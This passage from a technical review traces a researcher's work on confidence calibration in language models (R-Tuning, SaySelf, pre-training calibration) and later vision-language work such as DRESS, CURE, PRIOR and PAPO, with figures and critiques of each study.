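On Amazon reviews, the separate calibrator cut confidence in wrong answers from 82% to 3%, while confidence in right answers fell only from 97% to 77%. This separated right answers from wrong ones much more clearly, but ECE rose from about 5 to 21. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues balanced the calibrator's training data so that half the answers were wrong. T5 is wrong on only 9% of Amazon reviews, so the calibrator probably learned to greatly overestimate the error rate.

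The ANLI results are less encouraging, because both calibrators were more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. They had learned to lower confidence on unfamiliar text in general, which is useful, but not to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Chen and colleagues argue that lower confidence is reasonable where accuracy has dropped. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't help a user choose between two answers.

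The method also needs a lot of labelled data. The held-out Amazon set had 78,741 reviews, over three times as many as T5 had for the main task. With the smallest calibration set the researchers tried, the separate calibrator's confidence in wrong answers was 39% rather than 3%. They acknowledge that someone with limited data would have to divide it between the main task and calibration.

### Does the model know what it doesn't know?

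Earlier in 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans had trained GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words. In the 2022 comparison, a separate T5 that saw only the text and the answer did about as well as the model judging its own answers, which is evidence against interpreting GPT-3's stated uncertainty as self-knowledge. Chen and colleagues concluded that the method works because a model can learn from examples which answers are likely to be wrong.

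A third kind of calibrator, a small network that read the main model's internal values, where any self-knowledge should be, supports the same conclusion. On MNLI, its average confidence was 89% whether the answers were right or wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the network's small capacity, so it doesn't show that the information was missing. The outside model's success shows that a model can learn to give useful confidence scores without self-knowledge, but it doesn't prove that self-knowledge is absent.

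### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (2023) addresses this problem in models that write their answers. Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and Yong Lin led the work, and Chen was seventh of nine authors. The paper attributes invented facts to the way people fine-tune models, arguing that a model learns to guess if the fine-tuning data contain answers it didn't learn in pre-training.

They first ask the original model every question in the training data and check its answers. They then add a follow-up question to each example: did the model answer accurately from its internal knowledge? The reply is "I am sure" if the original model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. Every example keeps its correct answer. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model answers a new question and then completes the phrase "I am".

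Zhang and colleagues tested this on questions with no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives. A version of LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, refused to answer 96% to 98% of them, while the same model with ordinary fine-tuning refused 2% to 12%.

The gains were smaller on answerable questions. The researchers ranked the answers by confidence and scored, out of 100, how consistently the right answers came before the wrong ones. With the 13-billion-parameter model, R-Tuning averaged 76.0 over six datasets and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 71.7. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were almost equal, and R-Tuning was about ten points worse on two of the datasets.

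Refusal also reduces the number of correct answers, most clearly in a variant that replaces the answer with an admission of ignorance. On factual questions like those in its training data, the larger model answered only 44% but got 87% of those right. It therefore answered about 38% of all the questions correctly and 6% wrongly, compared with 67% and 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

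Another variant sorts the questions without using correct answers. It asks the model each question ten times and marks the half with the most disagreement as "unsure". On the same kind of factual question, this gave an ECE of 0.064, compared with 0.228 when confidence was the share of ten answers that agreed. ECE was lower in all twelve such comparisons. R-Tuning is still used as a reference method. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) includes it among its tests of refusal training because of its "broad adoption".

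### SaySelf

R-Tuning's two phrases can't express degrees of doubt, a limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained models to give a confidence from 1 to 10 and a written reason for their doubt. Tianyang Xu and Shujin Wu led the work, and Chen was one of two corresponding authors. The first stage builds the training data:

1. Ask the model each of 90,000 questions 100 times. The questions require it to combine several facts.
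2. Group similar responses, keep one from each group, and drop any question for which none of these is correct.
3. Set the confidence by the size of the correct response's group. If it holds 80 of the 100 responses, the confidence is 8.
4. Have GPT-4 compare the kept responses and summarise, in the first person, what the model is unsure about.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce the correct response, the summary and the confidence.

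One example question is when the town containing the Howard Centre was founded as a garden city. Some responses put the centre in Letchworth, founded in 1903, and others in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. The written reason describes this uncertainty about the location.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and receives a reward for each answer:

R = 1 − 2(I − c)²

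SaySelf trains a model to state its confidence using the reward 1 − 2(I − c)², where I is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.98 and a wrong one scores −0.62. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 1 − 2[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²], which is highest when c = p, so the model does best by giving its true chance of being right. A simpler reward, plus c for a right answer and minus c for a wrong one, is highest on average at a confidence of 1 when p is above one half and at 0 when p is below. In the group's tests with Mistral-7B, an open model, the simpler reward gave a calibration error of 0.61 on the main dataset, against 0.36 for SaySelf.

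The squared reward gives a wrong answer with zero confidence as much as a right answer with full confidence, so it doesn't favour accuracy as such. Accuracy on the main dataset fell from 37.1% after the first stage to 35.9% after the second, a small drop but in the expected direction.

SaySelf had the lowest calibration error on all six test datasets, ahead of R-Tuning and five other methods. Its margin over the next best method ranged from almost nothing to about 0.07. Its errors were still large, between 0.27 and 0.39. On HaluEval, a test of invented facts, the model was right 84% of the time, so giving full confidence to every answer would have produced an error of 0.16, lower than SaySelf's 0.27.

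The paper's formula for ECE, as printed, is also unusual because it skips the grouping and averages the gap between each answer's confidence and its correctness, counted as 1 or 0. By that formula, a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.42, although its true calibration error is zero. The figures therefore can't be compared with those of the 2022 study.

A separate test gives stronger support for the method. Average confidence was 0.74 on questions whose answer was in the accompanying text and 0.50 on the rest. That gap was nearly twice as large as the next best method's.

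Training without the written reasons raised the calibration error on every dataset, so the reasons helped. The model learned them from GPT-4's summaries of how the model's answers disagreed, so they aren't clear evidence of self-knowledge. Xu and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, in which case the reasons for doubt could mislead too.

Later researchers have kept the idea of rewarding accurate confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic reward that penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. *CoRA* (2026) adds a second language model that judges how well the reasoning supports the answer, and penalises confidence that lacks this support.

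### Calibration from pre-training alone

The 2022 study's broadest claim, that language models don't learn to become calibrated in training, now looks too strong. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models, which have been pre-trained but not trained to follow instructions, are well calibrated. They asked a model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. If a model is calibrated, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%.

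Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that pre-training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could predict text better by lowering the probability of the answer it rates most likely in those cases. Pre-training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers are likely to be distributed, even if it can't identify the correct one. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. For the other steps, they have proofs of weaker statements and experiments that fit the prediction.

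The theory also suggests that calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. It should also fail after reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than predicting text and so removes the pressure towards calibration. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

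This narrows the 2022 claim but doesn't refute it. Chen and colleagues studied models after fine-tuning on a particular task, and both groups found that later training can damage calibration. Even a well-calibrated model makes confident errors, since 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are wrong.

Step-by-step reasoning may also help a model state its confidence in words. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested six models that reason at length and found them better calibrated than models that don't. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) similarly advises letting a model do enough computation before trusting the confidence it reports. These results are compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' because the measures differ. Reasoning could make repeated answers agree too often and still help a model judge a single answer.

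In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a requested distribution, and the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. They use "calibration" in this sense and state that they are not studying uncertainty about answers, so their result has no direct bearing on Chen's claim about whether training can fix overconfidence.

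### Guessing is not the same as overconfidence

Refusal rates like those in the R-Tuning tests measure how often a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, not how well calibrated it is. A model that always guesses can be perfectly calibrated if it gives each guess 10% confidence and a tenth of the guesses are right. Even if a model rarely guesses, it may give full confidence to the few wrong answers it produces.

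### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

Miscalibration can also distort robustness tests. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to classify film reviews. They then lowered its temperature until its average confidence was 99.98%. This changed none of its predictions, so its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%, but its accuracy rose from 18% to 54% under the TextFooler attack and from 20% to 66% under DeepWordBug.

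These attacks try changes to the text and keep those that lower the model's confidence. When confidence stays close to 100% whatever the change, the search has almost nothing to guide it and can miss altered texts that would fool the model. The model had not become harder to fool, and most of the apparent gain disappeared once Raina and colleagues recalibrated it.

The same thing can happen by accident. One way of training models on adversarial samples rescales the training signal at each step, and the rescaling alone made models extremely overconfident. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks then rose from 20% to 58% for one common training method. Raina and colleagues recommend that testers adjust the temperature in every robustness evaluation.

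Changing the temperature would not affect an attacker who sees only the model's decisions. The illusion can mislead testers who use confidence scores to guide their search, as RobTest allows.

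## Alignment, images and reasoning, 2023 to 2026

Chen moved into new subjects while still working on confidence. Chen's publication list of June 2026 has 32 entries, ordered roughly from newest to oldest. Of the 16 oldest, 15 concern attacks, defences, robustness, calibration or detecting machine-written text. None of the 16 newest is mainly about an attack or a backdoor. They include R-Tuning and SaySelf, as well as work on models that read images, agents that write code, and ways to predict how well a larger model will perform.

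Chen's own statements from these years are about building capable models. An undated biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, gives the goal as general-purpose models that follow human instructions with few or no examples. The two problems it lists are how models can acquire knowledge from the web and how to draw out that knowledge for a task. The biography doesn't mention trustworthiness. In mid-2024, Chen's homepage described an interest in scalable ways to develop large foundation models.

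Chen doesn't seem to have explained the change, which coincided with the doctorate at Illinois, a summer at the research institute SRI International in 2023, and an internship at Amazon in 2024. The three SRI hosts are co-authors of the first two papers below, so that summer probably influenced the topics, though this is a guess from the dates. There is evidence that Chen carried one concern with reliability into new kinds of system, but also that Chen moved from security to general capability.

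### DRESS: learning from written criticism

In *DRESS*, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Such models usually learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. Chen and colleagues argued that this left the models prone to unhelpful, invented or harmful answers, and added a stage in which the model learns from comments on its own answers.

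They built the training data as follows:

1. An early version of DRESS answers 33,000 questions about images, 3,000 of which ask for something harmful.
2. GPT-4 reads each answer and a reference answer. For ordinary questions it also gets human-written descriptions of the image and the positions of objects in it. It never sees the image itself.
3. GPT-4 explains its opinion, scores the answer from 1 to 4, and suggests an improvement. It then shortens the explanation to five to seven words.
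4. The early model tries again on questions where it scored badly, with the suggestion in front of it. A conversation can run to four turns, and the last turn is always the reference answer.

The short verdict is the "critique" and the suggestion is the "refinement". They do different jobs in training. DRESS learns to produce each answer given its score and critique, so it sees bad answers labelled as bad and good ones labelled as good. It also learns to produce the next answer given the earlier ones and the suggestions for fixing them. For answer rⱼ in turn j, the loss is

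−log P(rⱼ | image, question, scoreⱼ, critiqueⱼ, all earlier turns with their feedback)

Chen and colleagues use a method they call conditional reinforcement learning. The model learns what answers of each quality look like, and at test time the researchers ask for one labelled "excellent". Despite the method's name, the model doesn't search for answers that earn a reward. The researchers also kept training it to caption images, because without this its average accuracy on three basic visual tests fell from 63.2% to 56.0%.

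The table compares DRESS with four of the six earlier models in the study. GPT-4 scored helpfulness and safety out of 100. The two middle columns show the percentage of captions that mention at least one object absent from the image, under two instructions.

| Model | Helpfulness | Invented object, first instruction | Invented object, second instruction | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 39.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
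| InstructBLIP | 72.6 | 3.5 | 14.5 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA | 56.3 | 31.1 | 61.5 | 38.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 60.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 |
| DRESS | 74.7 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 88.6 |

The paper's headline gains are 9.76% in helpfulness, 11.52% in honesty and 21.03% in harmlessness. The harmlessness figure matches the average of DRESS's relative gains over MiniGPT-4 in safety and in persuasiveness, which measures how effectively an answer dissuades the user from doing harm.

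The honesty result is the most independent of the three because it compares captions with human labels rather than GPT-4's judgments. Even so, BLIP-2 mentioned fewer nonexistent objects under the second instruction. "Honesty" here covers only such errors, not whether the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be wrong, which was the subject of Chen's calibration work.

The safety result calls for more caution. The test uses 1,110 harmful requests from VLSafe, a dataset the group had GPT-3.5 write for this study. DRESS had trained on 4,764 requests from the same dataset, 1,764 of them before the feedback stage, while the other models had trained on none. The group removed the feedback to measure its effect on helpfulness, where the score fell from 74.4 to 70.1, but did not do the same for safety. It is therefore unclear how much of the safety gain came from written criticism and how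 much from ordinary training on similar requests. VLSafe is also a single fixed set of hard examples, the kind of test Chen criticised in the 2023 work on robustness.

GPT-4 wrote the feedback and also scored the helpfulness and safety tests, so a model trained on its feedback had an advantage. On 300 sampled answers, GPT-4's judgments of harm mostly agreed with those of three human annotators. Human raters also scored DRESS above InstructBLIP for helpfulness, though only by 69.8 to 67.4. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-4's scores are badly wrong, but they don't address the safety test's similarity to what DRESS was trained on.

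DRESS also improved its answers over four rounds of advice, which the earlier models could not do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the advice with access to the reference answers, so some of the improvement may come from hints about those answers.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A model can also reach the right answer without getting the steps right. To test for this, Chen, Sikka and colleagues (2023) built CURE, a set of 1,622 examples, in *Measuring and Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Each example has an image, a question that needs some inference, and a chain of simpler questions leading up to it. In one, the model must infer that a girl is turning two today, and the simpler questions are about what is on the cake and what each candle represents. Every question has six answer options.

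GPT-4 wrote the simpler questions and the wrong options, starting from an existing dataset of images with human-written inferences. The researchers looked for common faults in six rounds and had GPT-4 remove examples with those faults. People then reviewed the rest. In a sample of 200, annotators found faults in 3%.

CURE has two measures of consistency. Forward consistency is how often the model gets the final answer right when it got every step right, and backward consistency is how often it got every step right when the final answer is right:

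forward = (both right) / (all steps right)

backward = (both right) / (final answer right)

The table gives the results in percent. CoTBLIP is the group's own method.

| | Final answer right | All steps right | Both right | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no image | 33.4 | 40.3 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 54.6 | 83.1 | 71.0 |
| CoTBLIP | 80.1 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
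| People | 93.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 95.5 | 91.4 |

BLIP-2, the best existing model, missed at least one step in 29% of the cases where its final answer was right, which a test of final answers alone would not detect. Based on the same figures, BLIP-2 was right 65% of the time when it missed a step and 83% of the time when it missed none, so the steps mattered less than they should. But people also got about 73% of final answers right after missing a step, which suggests that some of the steps aren't necessary.

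Without seeing any image, GPT-3.5 got every step right 40% of the time, while random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The wording of the questions and options must reveal a lot about the answers, even though one of the six filtering rounds was meant to remove examples that could be solved without the image. CURE also asks each step as a separate question, so it measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not whether the reasoning a model writes down produces its answer.

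Chen and colleagues trained CoTBLIP to write its reasoning before BLIP-2 answers the final question. CoTBLIP first learned to imitate reasoning written by a language model. It then wrote three versions of its reasoning for each image in a new set, and GPT-3.5 ranked them for interest, logic and faithfulness to the image. GPT-3.5 had only the image's caption, so it could treat a true detail as invented if the caption omitted it.

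The gain was about 4% in both final answers and forward consistency, while backward consistency hardly changed. The two gains are linked because CoTBLIP uses its reasoning only for the final question. Its scores on the steps therefore can't change, and any extra final answers it gets right after correct steps raise forward consistency.

Later researchers have continued to check reasoning steps. *TRACE*, by Imani, Moon and colleagues, also breaks problems into smaller questions, because final-answer scores hide errors in reasoning. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading captions or faulty reasoning to start from. Robustness fell substantially in openly available models trained by reinforcement learning, and fell further when the researchers also required consistent reasoning.

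### Does the model look at the picture?

In CURE, models often had the most trouble with the first step, usually a question about what is visible. Two later papers address this weakness through training. Both start from the observation that a vision-language model can often do well by relying on the text and making little use of the image. Yuan, Chen and colleagues had suspected similar shortcuts in text models.

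Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, trace the problem to captions from the web. In 100 captions they checked by hand, only 31.3% of the words related to the image. A typical caption might describe a small house with a lawn, then give its address and sale price. Ordinary pre-training gives every word equal weight, whether or not it relates to the image.

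Their method, PRIOR, gives more weight to words that are hard to guess without the picture. The researchers first train a text-only model on captions. If that model gives token i (a word or part of a word) the probability pᵢ, the token's weight is

wᵢ = 1 − pᵢ

and the new loss for a caption of k tokens is

L = −Σ k × (wᵢ / Σ wⱼ) × log P(tokenᵢ | image, earlier tokens)

If a text-only model gives the three tokens of a caption probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their raw weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. After scaling, the first token counts 0.2 times as much as in ordinary training, the second counts the same, and the third counts 1.8 times as much.

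PRIOR raised scores on six measures by an average of 19% for a model with a separate image encoder and 8% for a model without one. The 19% gain depends heavily on how briefly the researchers fine-tuned the models. After 20 steps of fine-tuning, one perception score was 918 with PRIOR and 576 without it. After 1,000 steps, the scores were 1,038 and 947, and the average gain over the six measures works out to about 9%.

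The improvement most relevant to trustworthiness was more lasting. PRIOR raised scores on POPE, which tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't there, by 6.3 points after 20 steps and 6.8 after 1,000. But for the model without a separate encoder, the best POPE scores with and without PRIOR were almost identical.

A word can be hard to guess for reasons unrelated to the picture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PRIOR gives high weights to rare names, addresses and prices, so the address and price of the house count for more than they should. In *Seeing the Image*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already objected to treating all caption words alike. They weighted each word by how much the model's prediction changed with the image, which is closer to what PRIOR is meant to estimate.

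Zhenhailong Wang, Xuehang Guo and colleagues took up the same problem in reinforcement learning in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025). Wang and Guo led the work, and Chen was eighth of eleven authors. They trained a small model with GRPO, a standard method that has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the correct answers. They reviewed 200 of the model's mistakes by hand and found that 67% came from misreading the image, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

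GRPO rewards a right answer whether or not the model used the picture. The new method, PAPO, takes each answer the model has written and compares how probable it is with the full image and with about 60% of the image blanked out. If the probability hardly changes, the model was probably not relying on the picture. PAPO adds a term that rewards a large difference:

J = J(GRPO) + γ × KL(full image ‖ masked image) − entropy penalties

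KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and γ sets the weight of the KL term. Entropy measures how unpredictable the model's output is. The penalties are needed because KL has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it while its answers get worse. With γ at 0.02, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9%. With γ at 0.04, training broke down and accuracy fell to 34.4%. In the group's examples of such a breakdown, the model filled its reasoning with unrelated words.

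PAPO raised the average accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 58.8% to 61.7%. The largest improvement was in counting objects, from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper's top figure, a gain of 17.5%, comes from a comparison with DAPO, another method, whose training had collapsed. The gains of 4% to 6% in the other comparisons are a better guide. Perception errors fell by 30.5%. The accuracy figures come from exact matches with known answers, so unlike those for DRESS, they don't depend on a language model's judgement.

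PAPO applies its extra term to every word of an answer, but *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* reports that only a small share of the words a model generates depend strongly on the image. Wang and colleagues, who developed PAPO, suggest applying the term more selectively.

### Work at NVIDIA

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to reason. Chen is one of ten authors credited with equal technical contributions. The method applies reinforcement learning to one kind of task at a time: first human preferences, then following instructions, mathematics, programming contests and finally software repair. The tasks are kept separate because checking a program takes much longer than checking a mathematical answer, so mixing the two slows training. Later stages rarely undid the gains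 from earlier ones. On one set of programming problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.6%, slightly above the 73.3% of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 671-billion-parameter model that had supplied some of the smaller model's training examples.

The main results cover general knowledge, mathematics, code, software tool use and "alignment". The three alignment tests measure whether a judge prefers the model's answers and whether the model follows instructions exactly. The main results do not cover safety, robustness or calibration, although the fine-tuning data includes safety examples. In DRESS, by contrast, alignment included refusing harmful requests and not inventing things.

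Two more reports followed in March and April 2026, according to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers. Nemotron-Cascade 2 reached gold-medal level in the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics and in the world finals of a university programming contest, according to NVIDIA's page *Sparse Attention Still Has a Dense Problem*. Nemotron 3 Super is a model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. Chen is credited with work on its reinforcement learning for software engineering agents, so even a safety chapter in that report would be little evidence of Chen's own agenda.

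Chen's papers from 2023 and 2024 support the view that trustworthiness was a single continuing concern. R-Tuning and SaySelf dealt with confidence, DRESS with invented and harmful content, and CURE with failures that a final score does not show. The two papers on attention to images partly continue this concern. The 2026 paper on captions states that fewer hallucinations would make models "more trustworthy", but it does so in a closing note on broader impacts, and only one of its six measures tests for hallucination.

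The three papers Chen has led or co-led since DRESS and CURE fit the second reading better. The paper on captions, *A Single Transformer for Scalable Vision-Language Modeling* and *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* are all mainly about building better models or predicting their performance. Together with the NVIDIA work, they suggest a real but gradual move to general capability. Chen's research began with attacks on models but had largely moved away from them by 2024.
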